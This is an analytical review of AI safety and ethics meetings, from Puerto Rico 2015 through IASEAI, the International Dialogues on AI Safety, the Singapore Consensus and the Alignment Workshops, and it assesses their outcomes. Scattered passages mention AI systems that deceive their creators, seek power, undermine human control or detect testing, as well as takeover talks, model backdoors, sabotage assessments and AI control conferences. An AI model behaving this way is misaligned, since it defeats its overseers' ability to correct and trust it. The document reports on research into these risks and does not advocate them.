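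The figures for people are much weaker evidence of a deep division than they seem, since 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. That label may exaggerate how many people really work in both fields, because an author with five safety papers becomes mixed as soon as one of them matches an ethics keyword. Still, a network in which half of the members are mixed doesn't fit well with the idea of two separate camps.

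Part of the separation between safety and ethics authors comes from how the paper defines its labels. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never be co-authors, because any paper they wrote together would count for both and make at least one of them mixed. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because random labels can mark one co-author as safety and another as ethics.

The 83.1% is also higher than the figure for either camp (73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors). Roytburg and Miller do not explain how this is possible. The most likely explanation is that they count ties between two mixed authors as ties within one group. If so, they are treating collaboration between people who work in both fields as evidence that the fields are separate.

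The claim refers to 5% of papers, but the paper's own table measures the best-connected 5% of authors. They lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps, and on 86.4% with shuffled labels. Nearly all of this concentration arises because a few people write with many others, as in most sciences. Roytburg and Miller also call the links fragile, because the share of paths running through the top 1% of authors falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected people. However, that share also falls to zero in their randomised networks.

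The evidence about papers is stronger. Few papers use the vocabulary of both fields, and in a separate count, Silva also found very few safety papers at ethics conferences. Both studies leave out preprints, where much AI safety work appears. It seems that the two literatures are mostly separate, and that nobody yet knows how much the people in the two fields overlap.

The Harvard symposia mainly helped people who already had some common ground, so a general session for safety and ethics researchers would probably produce conversation but few projects. A small workshop on one problem that both groups study, such as how to audit a model that its makers cannot fully explain, has a better chance of leading to projects. Researchers who have published in both fields would be the obvious people to invite first.

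### IASEAI as a test of the broad approach

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has tried to bring both groups together on a large scale. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with it, a steering committee led by Stuart Russell began planning the association in May 2024, after the summit at Bletchley Park. The association became a non-profit that November and now has more than 2,000 members. Its council includes Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, both known for their work on AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller cite a talk by Luccioni, *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*, as a sign of the growing split, so her seat on the council is a small success.

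The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before the French government's AI summit. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* describes it as free and invitation-only. People applied for an invitation by sending in a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, hosted the conference at its headquarters and listed a livestream. This let the organisers choose who attended in person while anyone could follow the talks online, but it also made everything said on stage public.

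The speakers came from both fields and from industry. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* mentions Russell, Mitchell, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, and describes a sense of urgency at the event. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). A statement from such a broad group carries more weight with governments than one from safety researchers alone, but it probably can't be as specific.

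Free admission requires a donor. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) records a recommended grant of $1.85 million for general support, and a second grant page from July 2026 adds $1.95 million. The institute is best known for its warnings about catastrophic risks. Ethics researchers who suspect safety donors of setting the agenda could reasonably ask how much say the institute has, and the best way to address that concern would be to add a second large donor from the ethics side.

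An IASEAI attendee who organises AI safety events praised the conference's venue and its mix of safety and ethics people, but thought it had missed most of its potential value. In this critic's view, networking provides 70–90% of the value of such an event, and IASEAI did little to help with it. There was no app for finding relevant people and booking one-on-ones. First-time attendees tended to stay with people they knew, and those who approached strangers met them more or less at random. The critic had also heard that only a couple of the roughly 650 participants worked for governments, even though both the safety and ethics communities want to influence policy.

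The percentage is a guess, but the complaint fits the research. Inviting people from two fields makes new partnerships possible, but the Harvard results suggest that attending the same event does little by itself to start them. The more varied the guests, the less likely two strangers are to have anything to work on together, so broad events need more organised matchmaking than specialised ones.

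Someone familiar with IASEAI's plans replied that the association was seriously considering such an app for 2026. The same person accepted that more officials should have come but said this was hard to arrange. IASEAI had not secured funding for the February event until late 2024, when senior officials' diaries were already full, and several other events in Paris competed for them that week. This seems a fair defence for a first conference. It also shows that free tickets do little to attract senior officials, for whom early notice matters more than price.

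Attendance at the first conference is uncertain. CDAC Network reports thousands of participants, far more than the critic's figure of 650, and the difference may be people who watched online. The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House in Paris (Werner, 2026, *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26*). Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* puts attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. The article is enthusiastic, calling the conference the year's most important meeting on AI governance, but the number is plausible.

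The programme had become more practical by then. Researchers from DFKI, a German AI research centre, ran a workshop there on strengthening collaboration between disciplines, according to the centre's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*. Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study at the same conference, observed that IASEAI's call for papers still put safety and ethics in different tracks. They propose joint tracks with mixed review panels, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. Mixed panels would be easy to introduce, but requiring joint papers at submission could backfire by admitting only people who had already found a partner. IASEAI would do better to admit technical and social scientists separately and help them find partners at the event.

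## Closed meetings that write a statement or a research agenda

A small invited group can argue line by line over a public statement, a set of principles or a list of research problems. This is rarely possible at a conference of several hundred people. Organisers want such a text because people who were not at the meeting can then sign it, cite it or fund the work it recommends.

The procedure has changed little since 2015. The organisers choose the participants, and a few people write a draft or collect written suggestions. The participants discuss the draft or suggestions in private, partly in small groups, and the organisers find out how many support the result. The organisers then publish the document and look for money or political backing.

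### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute's conference in San Juan is the best example for tracing all these steps. A large donation came soon afterwards, and a second donor published a candid account of how the institute gave the money away.

About 80 people attended, most of them AI researchers and industry leaders, with some economists, lawyers and ethicists. The eleven-member organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research and both chairs of the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Mainstream AI researchers were probably much less likely to ignore an invitation from these people than one from MIRI.

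According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out and applied the Chatham House Rule. They also promised not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission, which is stricter than the rule. After the conference they published the programme, the participant list and many of the speakers' slides.

The first morning had one review talk on each of the four themes, so that lawyers and computer scientists would start with the same background. Each theme then had a three-hour session, with a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel. On both full days, participants had more than two hours after lunch for free time or small discussions on the beach, and the groups reported back for 15 minutes.

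The organisers left the most divisive subject, whether machines might rapidly improve themselves beyond human control, until the second evening. They asked people in that morning's session to save questions about machines' goals and ethics until then. The four speakers that evening were Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped to pay for the conference.

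The conference's main products were an open letter and a longer document on research priorities. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, credits the first drafts to Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey. Conn (2015) reports in *2015*, the Future of Life Institute's review of its year, that essentially everyone had signed the letter by the end of the conference. The Future of Life Institute published it shortly afterwards, and thousands more people signed. The letter was easy to sign because it contained only a general call for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, and few researchers object to more research. The details were in the priorities document.

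### From the letter to 37 grants

Musk gave the institute $10 million for a research programme based on the priorities document. Conn says the gift was announced at the end of the conference, while Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) says it was announced afterwards. The institute's press release is dated 15 January.

The institute then invited proposals for a first round of grants worth about $6 million. It was the field's first formal call for proposals, and nearly 300 applicants responded. Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic. They concluded that the institute would have to reject promising projects for lack of money. Open Philanthropy promised at least $1 million around May and settled on $1,186,000 after its staff attended the review panel's meeting in late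 June.

On 1 July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Three projects were about how AI systems could learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Others were about AI systems that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control of autonomous weapons. The institute also funded a new centre for AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge.

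Open Philanthropy's grant also solved a practical problem. Musk's gift had to be spent evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, but many applicants wanted money for only one or two years, which would have left part of the later years' money unspent. The grant could pay for short projects, and many applicants agreed to spread their work over a longer period.

Other parts of the process went less well. The institute, run entirely by volunteers, worked to a tight schedule, and some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. It capped overheads, the share of a grant that universities take for running costs, at 15%, and applicants were unsure whether to negotiate this with their universities. It also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that such small sums were hardly worth the work of applying, and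 some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between the rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, was under-represented among the winners.

Open Philanthropy concluded that it should have people from the relevant academic field check a call for proposals before it goes out. Organisers who hope for a donation could do this before the meeting.

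### How much the meeting caused

Conn's claim that few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference may be true of the profession, but it was much less true of the guests. Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and several of their colleagues had worked on the subject for years, and the organising committee already thought it deserved a conference. A signature from someone who was already concerned about safety doesn't show that the meeting changed their mind. Selman attributes the wider change of opinion to better machine perception, which would also mean that the meeting played a small role.

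Much of the research was also already under way. The Future of Humanity Institute points to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an Oxford research programme on future technology and a fellowship, all of which predate the conference. The three people who drafted the letter could have published something similar without going to Puerto Rico, though probably with fewer signatures from industry.

The evidence for the meeting's influence is stronger on funding. Musk attended, spoke and announced his gift within two weeks. Nobody can tell whether he would have given the same amount anyway, but the conference at least gave him a list of research problems and an organisation ready to receive the money. Open Philanthropy named AI risk as a priority in March 2015 and might have found other projects to support. It thought some of the extra projects would have found money elsewhere, but doubted that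 most would.

At least five grant recipients had been in Puerto Rico: Russell, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano, Thomas Dietterich and Heather Roff. So had Howie Lempel, who led Open Philanthropy's review of the applications. The money may have gone to insiders, or the organisers may have invited many of the people best placed to do the work. Open Philanthropy believed that the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor established safety researchers. The call reached well beyond the guest list, as there were nearly four times as many applications as guests.

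Overall, the conference probably brought the money forward and made the subject more respectable, but contributed fewer of the ideas.

### Drafts and memos before the meeting

Later organisers put more work into the weeks before a meeting. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came from a conference organised by the Singapore government, began as a consultation draft by an eight-person committee. The committee drew on more than a dozen existing research agendas and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. All participants received the draft, and the writers revised it several times in response to written comments and in-person discussions. The meeting itself lasted one day, 26 April 2025, and more than 100 people from 11 countries attended.

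A draft saves a lot of time, but its writers largely decide what everyone else will argue about. Participants are more likely to object to a sentence in front of them than to notice that a whole subject is missing.

Some organisers of coordination meetings, where senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders compare plans, now let the participants set the agenda through memos. It works as follows:

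1. Before the event, participants send in short papers about a problem, a plan or a disagreement.
2. The organisers check the memos and put them on a shared web page.
3. Participants read them and vote for the ones they want to discuss.
4. The organisers sort the memos by votes and decide what a session could add to each of the popular ones.
5. The session often starts with 10 to 15 minutes in which everyone writes comments on the memo. Participants then vote on which points to discuss aloud.

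The organisers adapt the last step to each memo. An author who needs ideas for a project might ask participants to propose some and vote on them. A memo that makes an announcement may need no session. The organisers seldom ask the author to give a talk, because participants have already read what the author would say.

Reading is also faster than listening. A 20-minute talk at 130 words a minute contains about 2,600 words, which an average adult reading 240 words a minute would finish in 11 minutes. Participants can spend the time saved on conversation, and these organisers set aside more than half of the event for one-on-ones.

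There is little evidence that memos work well. Some participants report that reading them was one of the best uses of their time, but the organisers have published no comparison with ordinary talks, and they admit that some sessions go badly. Votes on memos can also be misleading. At one event the organisers highlighted a few memos before most people had voted, which probably drew votes to them. And a memo that interests only five people may lead to a better discussion than one that mildly interests fifty.

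Memos suit a meeting meant to help people adjust their own plans. If the participants have to publish something together, someone still has to turn the discussion into a single text and find out who agrees with it.

### Deciding what counts as agreement

The Future of Life Institute used the most explicit method at its second conference, at Asilomar in January 2017, where it sought to produce a set of principles for AI. It surveyed the participants beforehand and substantially revised its list of principles in response. At the conference, small groups discussed the revised list, improved some principles and added new ones. Where they could not agree on a wording, they kept several competing versions. The organisers then surveyed everyone on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

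A threshold that high lets eleven people in a meeting of 100 block a principle, and the easiest way to win them over is to make the wording more general. The last of the 23 principles, for example, allows superintelligence to be developed only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals", which people with very different ideals can all support. A lower threshold would have let through more specific principles, but critics could then have pointed to the people who voted against them.

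The Singapore Consensus aims for "broad consensus" and reports no vote, so readers can't tell whether nearly everyone supported a priority or most participants just didn't object to it. This matters less for a list of research topics than for a set of rules, because a researcher can ignore a topic without breaking a commitment. But the uncertainty still makes the list less useful to a funder, who has to choose between topics.

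Organisers can also avoid the problem by inviting only people who already agree. FAR.AI's listing, *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, describes a workshop in Berkeley on 19 April 2024 for scientists who had "independently converged" on similar ideas. They wanted quantitative guarantees that an AI system is safe, whereas most developers rely on testing systems after building them. The resulting position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), came out the next month.

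The proposal has three components. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable, and a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world. A verifier then checks whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate. The paper also proposes that developers bear the burden of proving safety for systems above a certain level of risk or capability.

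The paper brings together at least seven earlier agendas, published between 2020 and 2024 by researchers including Russell, Tegmark, Bengio and David Dalrymple. The basic ideas therefore predate the workshop, which gave them a common name and structure. That made the approach easier to discuss, and a Guaranteed Safe AI Summit followed. One of the people behind the summit works on a programme with similar aims at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple also works at ARIA, so people like him probably did more than the workshop to interest the agency in the approach.

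Funders can also attend the meeting. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) is the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025 for the US National Science Foundation. Three of the foundation's staff took part, so the researchers could make their case directly to a major funder.

| Meeting | Who supplied the first text | How the organisers established agreement | Result |
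|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | Three researchers | Participants chose whether to sign | Open letter, research priorities and a grant programme |
| Asilomar, 2017 | The organisers, after a survey | At least 90% support in a final survey | 23 principles |
| Guaranteed Safe AI workshop, 2024 | Participants and others, in earlier research agendas | Invitations to people with similar views | Position paper |
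| International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–2026 | Scientists and governance experts at each meeting | Participants chose whether to sign | Five statements |
| Singapore, 2025 and 2026 | A committee | Several rounds of comments, with no reported vote | Two lists of research priorities |

### Chinese and Western scientists

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, people whose governments are rivals try to reach agreement. Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023, just before the Bletchley Park summit. Yao and Zhang are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang used to be president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues. It started as a project of FAR.AI and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

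These are "track II" meetings, at which private experts discuss what their governments find hard to discuss officially. The International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes how the scientists and governance experts usually talk among themselves and agree on a statement, then present it to officials or company executives.

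In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI developer should cross, prohibiting systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The organisers report that senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically the next day. In Venice that September, the scientists called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies and said developers should demonstrate that their systems would stay within the red lines. Al-Sibai's *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment* describes the Venice statement as detailed about remedies but relatively vague about the risks.

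The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, and the scientists were much more specific than before. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full statement. The signatories predicted that, on current trends, groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They asked for a legal agreement because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. They also recommended mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA to address biological risks.

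The dated prediction is useful because anyone can check it in April 2027. The narrower subject probably helped too. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals to be able to shut down its hospitals, whereas limits on the most capable models would affect their competition with each other.

It is hard to say what the dialogues have achieved. They have kept senior scientists from both countries in contact for two and a half years and given them access to officials. But enthusiasm in a private meeting isn't binding, and the only evidence for it is the organisers' account. The most important companies are also mostly absent. The signatories of the first four statements include people from Anthropic, Zhipu AI and ByteDance, but nobody listed as working for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

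The Singapore conference has had more success with companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, had more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Bengio and colleagues deliberately left out policy research and emphasised problems on which competitors could cooperate while giving up little. They compare this to how Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for customers. All the contributors took part as individuals, so employees could help with the document without committing their companies.

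The first version had covered risk assessment, the development of safer systems and control after release. In 2026 the writers gave a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, a section of its own, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also gave more attention to three problems:

- the growing misuse of AI, especially for cyberattacks and sexual abuse material;
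- open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and which they estimated were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models;
- models that can tell when someone is testing them or can undermine human control.

A companion report covers risks from AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks largely on their own. Repeating the meeting every year has kept the agenda up to date, while the Asilomar principles have not changed since 2017.

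### Statements without enforcement

Critics most often complain that nothing happens to anyone who ignores these documents. More than 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,300 other people have signed the Asilomar principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) reproduces a California legislative resolution that lists all 23. The resolution gives the principles official recognition, but a resolution of this kind isn't a law and doesn't make anyone responsible for checking whether companies follow them.

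The Beijing red lines are a harder test because they are specific enough that people can tell when one has been crossed. Sixteen months after proposing them, several of the same scientists met in Shanghai and wrote that some AI systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. Developers had kept building more capable systems, and no authority had the power to stop them.

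Organisers can fairly reply that scientists have no power to enforce anything, and that a statement gives governments something to adopt later. The Singapore Consensus says that it is not a policy document. It also says that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. This weakens the case for holding more meetings to list research priorities. If companies aren't using the methods they already have, it is more urgent to meet with regulators, insurers or large customers.

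Some scientists have turned to open letters instead. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and others from 34 countries published one on 13 October 2026. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and argued that voluntary commitments by companies were inadequate. An open letter can collect many more names than a statement from a closed meeting, but most signatories have no part in the wording, and signing gives them no chance to talk privately with the people the letter is meant to persuade.

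### Agreement by invitation

Organisers can get almost any consensus they want by choosing who attends. The same few people also appear at many of these meetings. Russell and Tegmark helped draft the Puerto Rico letter, signed statements at the International Dialogues and served on the Singapore committee in both years. All four founders of the dialogues were on the Singapore committee in 2026. Agreement among the documents is therefore much weaker evidence of a scientific consensus than it would be if separate groups had written them.

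Consulting more widely can produce different results. The United Nations held six months of consultations before its 2026 AI meeting and received over 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first. Only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop their own AI skills and infrastructure. A meeting of safety researchers would be unlikely to choose that priority, and the researchers may be surprised when governments don't share theirs.

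Closed meetings can also easily leave out sceptics. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter and sees the recent security incidents mainly as engineering failures. A statement that he and Bengio could both sign would probably be more modest, but it would be harder to dismiss as the view of one camp.

Organisers have answered this criticism in different ways. FAR.AI was open about inviting people with similar views to the Guaranteed Safe AI workshop, which is reasonable for a position paper that doesn't claim to speak for the whole field. After settling the wording of its principles, the Future of Life Institute set up a public page for discussing them and, in *Principles Discussion*, invited readers to disagree. Organisers could do better by sending the draft to a few informed critics before the meeting and publishing their objections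 with the final text. They could also publish the level of support for each item. The Asilomar organisers collected those figures in their final survey, so this would take almost no extra work.

### Secrecy

Confidentiality prevents outsiders from seeing who proposed a sentence, who weakened it or whether a company's employees argued against it. The Future of Life Institute kept the press out of its Puerto Rico meeting so that people would speak more candidly. It's plausible that privacy has this effect, particularly on employees who disagree with their company or Chinese and American scientists discussing security, but nobody has compared private and public versions of the same meeting.

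Organisers can keep a meeting's discussion private and still publish the guest list, the funders, the first draft and the method used to reach agreement. The first draft would be especially informative, because readers could compare it with the final text to see what the meeting changed.

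## Research workshops that mix academics and company researchers

Closed meetings can recommend research, but other people usually have to do it. Many of those with suitable skills are machine learning researchers who have never worked on alignment and would be unlikely to fly to another continent for a workshop on it. Since 2023, organisers have tried to reach them through one- or two-day workshops, often held alongside a major machine learning conference. They consist of short talks, small breakout groups and one-on-one meetings. Researchers from frontier AI companies attend alongside the academics, and their presence is a main attraction of these workshops but also the most disputed thing about them.

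### Beside a conference or inside it

People attending leading machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have already arranged their travel, usually at an employer's expense, so the organiser of a workshop on the previous day only has to persuade them to arrive early. A party can reach more people than the workshop itself. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) reports that 149 people took part in an Alignment Workshop in New Orleans just before NeurIPS in December 2023, and over 500 came to its evening social event.

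An organiser can also apply for a place in the conference's programme. *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, by Hendrycks, Krakovna and colleagues, announced a virtual workshop of this kind for NeurIPS 2022, on robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. ICML 2026 hosted the second workshop on technical AI governance research, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers there by MIRI staff. One is about how far training a model across many scattered computers would weaken governments' ability to control AI by controlling chips.

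Official workshops are open to people registered for the conference, and they give academics a paper to put on their CVs. But organisers have to compete for a slot, and NeurIPS said it wished it could have accepted many more proposals for 2026. Organisers also can't choose their audience or promise confidentiality, as they could at a separate event.

Researchers in Seoul for ICML in July 2026 could choose from at least three safety events: the governance workshop, an Alignment Workshop, and the Ministry of Science and ICT's two-day *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security (SFASS)*. According to its registration page, the forum's partners include Microsoft and Google, and applicants don't need an ICML ticket.

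### The Alignment Workshops

Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organised the first Alignment Workshop, in San Francisco in February 2023. According to *Alignment workshop talks*, the 80 guests were leading machine learning researchers. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, opened with a talk on the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Paul Christiano explained how misaligned systems might take over.

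The organisers also set aside 19 slots for lightning talks of a few minutes each, in which guests could connect alignment with subjects they already knew. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, talked about cryptographic back doors in language models. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's talk, "More intelligent agents behave less coherently", went against the common worry that more capable systems will pursue their goals more relentlessly. Sceptical experts are probably more willing to attend if they can argue their own case.

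FAR.AI has run the series since the New Orleans workshop. The table combines the dates in *Past Events* with the attendance that FAR.AI reported for each workshop.

| Date | Place | Nearby conference | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–28 February 2023 | San Francisco | None | 80 |
| 10–11 December 2023 | New Orleans | NeurIPS | 149 |
| 21 July 2024 | Vienna | ICML | Not stated |
| 24–25 October 2024 | Santa Cruz, California | None | 160 |
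| 23 April 2025 | Singapore | ICLR | Over 150 |
| 1–2 December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS | Over 300 |
| 2–3 March 2026 | London | None | Over 200 |
| 6 July 2026 | Seoul | ICML | Nearly 200 |

FAR.AI's *Events* lists no Alignment Workshop for December 2026, and the next one is in San Francisco on 24 and 25 April 2027. FAR.AI gives no reason for the gap, but NeurIPS has divided its 2026 workshops between Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, so a workshop held alongside it would not have had most of the researchers in the same city.

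FAR.AI works on each event with a small programme committee. The San Diego committee included Roger Grosse, whom *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists under both Anthropic and the University of Toronto. *London Alignment Workshop* lists Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind as a committee member. The two committee members listed for Seoul were academics from South Korea and China, which probably helped FAR.AI find speakers in a region where it had held only one earlier workshop.

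The programmes are dense. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports over 40 presentations in a single day, including 20 lightning talks of five minutes each. The London workshop had three keynotes, 12 main talks and 19 lightning talks over two days, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). This format suits newcomers to alignment who want to find out quickly what others are working on, but small groups work better for finding a collaborator.

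Workshop attendees also meet one-on-one. In *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a former physicist describes having three or four of these meetings a day at a FAR.AI workshop in London. The application form asked about the writer's background, what they hoped to learn and whom they wanted to meet. FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the applicants from the writer's fellowship programme.

The writer was studying how to check whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge or only stopped showing it, and asked many of the people they met the same technical question. Two of them separately recommended the same researcher, who then criticised the project as thoroughly as a peer reviewer would. Another researcher, whom the writer met over coffee, suggested a possible collaboration. The writer found the talks a useful survey of the field but got more out of the conversations.

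This fits the research on other sciences, though it is only one person's experience. The writer published the account in the same month as the workshop, too early to know whether the collaboration would happen. FAR.AI could probably make such meetings more likely by replacing a few talks with small assigned groups. It already asks applicants whom they want to meet, so it has much of the information it would need.

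### Testimonials and evidence

FAR.AI makes large claims about the series. Tan calls the New Orleans workshop a catalyst that "brought AI alignment into the mainstream", but her only evidence is the participants' seniority and positive feedback. ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and governments had met at Bletchley Park the month before, so alignment would have received far more attention even without the workshop.

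The testimonials on *Events* are enthusiastic, but most come from people with a connection to the workshops. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who calls the series her "go-to event in alignment", gave the opening talk at the Santa Cruz workshop and sat on its programme committee (*Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*, 2024). Among the others quoted, Yoshua Bengio has given at least three of the keynotes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face spoke in Seoul, and James Fox works for Schmidt Sciences, one of FAR.AI's funders. The exception seems to be Brad Knox of the University of Texas, who calls the workshop "the most productive academic event per unit of time" that he has attended. The praise may well be deserved, but FAR.AI chose whom to quote on this promotional page, and it quotes no dissatisfied guests.

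The growth in attendance is better evidence. Well over a hundred busy researchers have attended each workshop since 2023 for which FAR.AI gives a figure, so many people evidently expect to benefit from going. But a funder can't tell from attendance whether the workshops lead to more or better research. In its reports on the Santa Cruz, Singapore, San Diego and London workshops, FAR.AI describes dozens of talks but doesn't say how many collaborations followed or how many academics took up alignment afterwards.

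The cost of these workshops may be modest. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop, or about $1,100 for each of the 149 participants, though the grant may not have covered the full cost. If FAR.AI had asked participants a year later about new projects and collaborators, Open Philanthropy could have compared the cost with some results.

FAR.AI also does its own research, which affects how it describes the events. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, argued in London that AI safety mainly lacks a shared standard for what counts as a safe system, and that the field should become more like engineering. Four months later, FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) identified the need for reliable measurements and enforceable standards as the day's common theme. Several speakers did talk about measurement, but FAR.AI is not a neutral judge of what they agreed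 on.

### ILIAD, the Technical AI Safety Conference and ControlConf

ILIAD, a five-day conference in Berkeley on mathematical approaches to alignment, leaves much more of the programme to its participants. The subjects include singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how models learn, and agent foundations, which studies what it means mathematically for a system to have goals. *Announcing ILIAD* promised both subject tracks and unconference sessions for over 100 researchers in 2024. *Announcing ILIAD2* described the programme for the second meeting, in August 2025, as participant-led. The organisers expected 150 to 200 people at the third, on 3–7 August 2026, according to *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID*. Tickets are free, and participants can apply for help with travel and accommodation.

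An unconference suits this group because someone with a new proof may need an afternoon at a whiteboard with a few people who can follow it, and the organisers can't know in advance which proofs will be ready. The open schedule also makes ILIAD harder for newcomers, who may not know which sessions to propose or join.

ILIAD also gives theorists a meeting that doesn't depend on the interests of AI companies. At the London Alignment Workshop, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that many theoretical proposals had little to do with how developers train and deploy modern models. He advised theorists to choose topics that practitioners care about, make testable predictions and account for computing costs. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants a company to use their work soon. But if everyone followed it, few people would study problems that companies don't have yet, and theorists need somewhere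 to discuss those too.

The Technical AI Safety Conference is open to almost anyone. The first, held by AI Safety Tokyo in April 2024, was free and limited to 150 people, according to *Announcing TAIS 2024*. The second, also in Tokyo, lasted an afternoon and had 169 attendees, according to *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*. For the May 2026 conference in Oxford, the organisers offered up to 300 places, including staff and speakers, on a first-come, first-served basis and set no limit on online viewers. People without a speaking slot could show their work on posters during the breaks. The organisers also invited Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, to argue that large language models are not the way to alignment.

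At events with open admission, experienced researchers may find that they are mostly there to teach. After an earlier alignment conference in Japan, feedback suggested that people who already knew the subject got little out of it, so the organisers of the 2024 conference asked their speakers whether taking part had been worthwhile. In *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well*, they report that 15 of the 19 speakers replied and that 13 of them thought it had been worth the effort and lost time. They warn that dissatisfied speakers may not have replied, but even if all four who didn't reply were dissatisfied, most of the 19 would still have found it worthwhile.

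ControlConf is for people interested in one subfield, AI control. *London ControlConf 2025* describes the first, on 27 and 28 March 2025, as a collaboration between Redwood Research (a non-profit that works on control), FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests frontier models). Redwood and FAR.AI organised the second in Berkeley in April 2026 (*Berkeley ControlConf 2026*), and *ControlConf 2026* (2026) puts attendance at 200.

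On 28 September 2026, FAR.AI and a local non-profit also held an invitation-only workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for researchers from Harvard, MIT and other universities in the area. Such events may help academics find collaborators outside companies, but attendees won't learn as much about how companies build and test models.

### What company researchers contribute

Company researchers can describe practices that outsiders rarely see. At the San Diego workshop, Sam Bowman explained how Anthropic had spent six months, and used information from hundreds of people, to assess whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), he said that working with real deployments had revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises missed. Maja Trębacz said that an OpenAI model reviewed all of the company's internal code changes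 and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. An academic could design a similar system but would struggle to learn how thousands of professional programmers respond to it.

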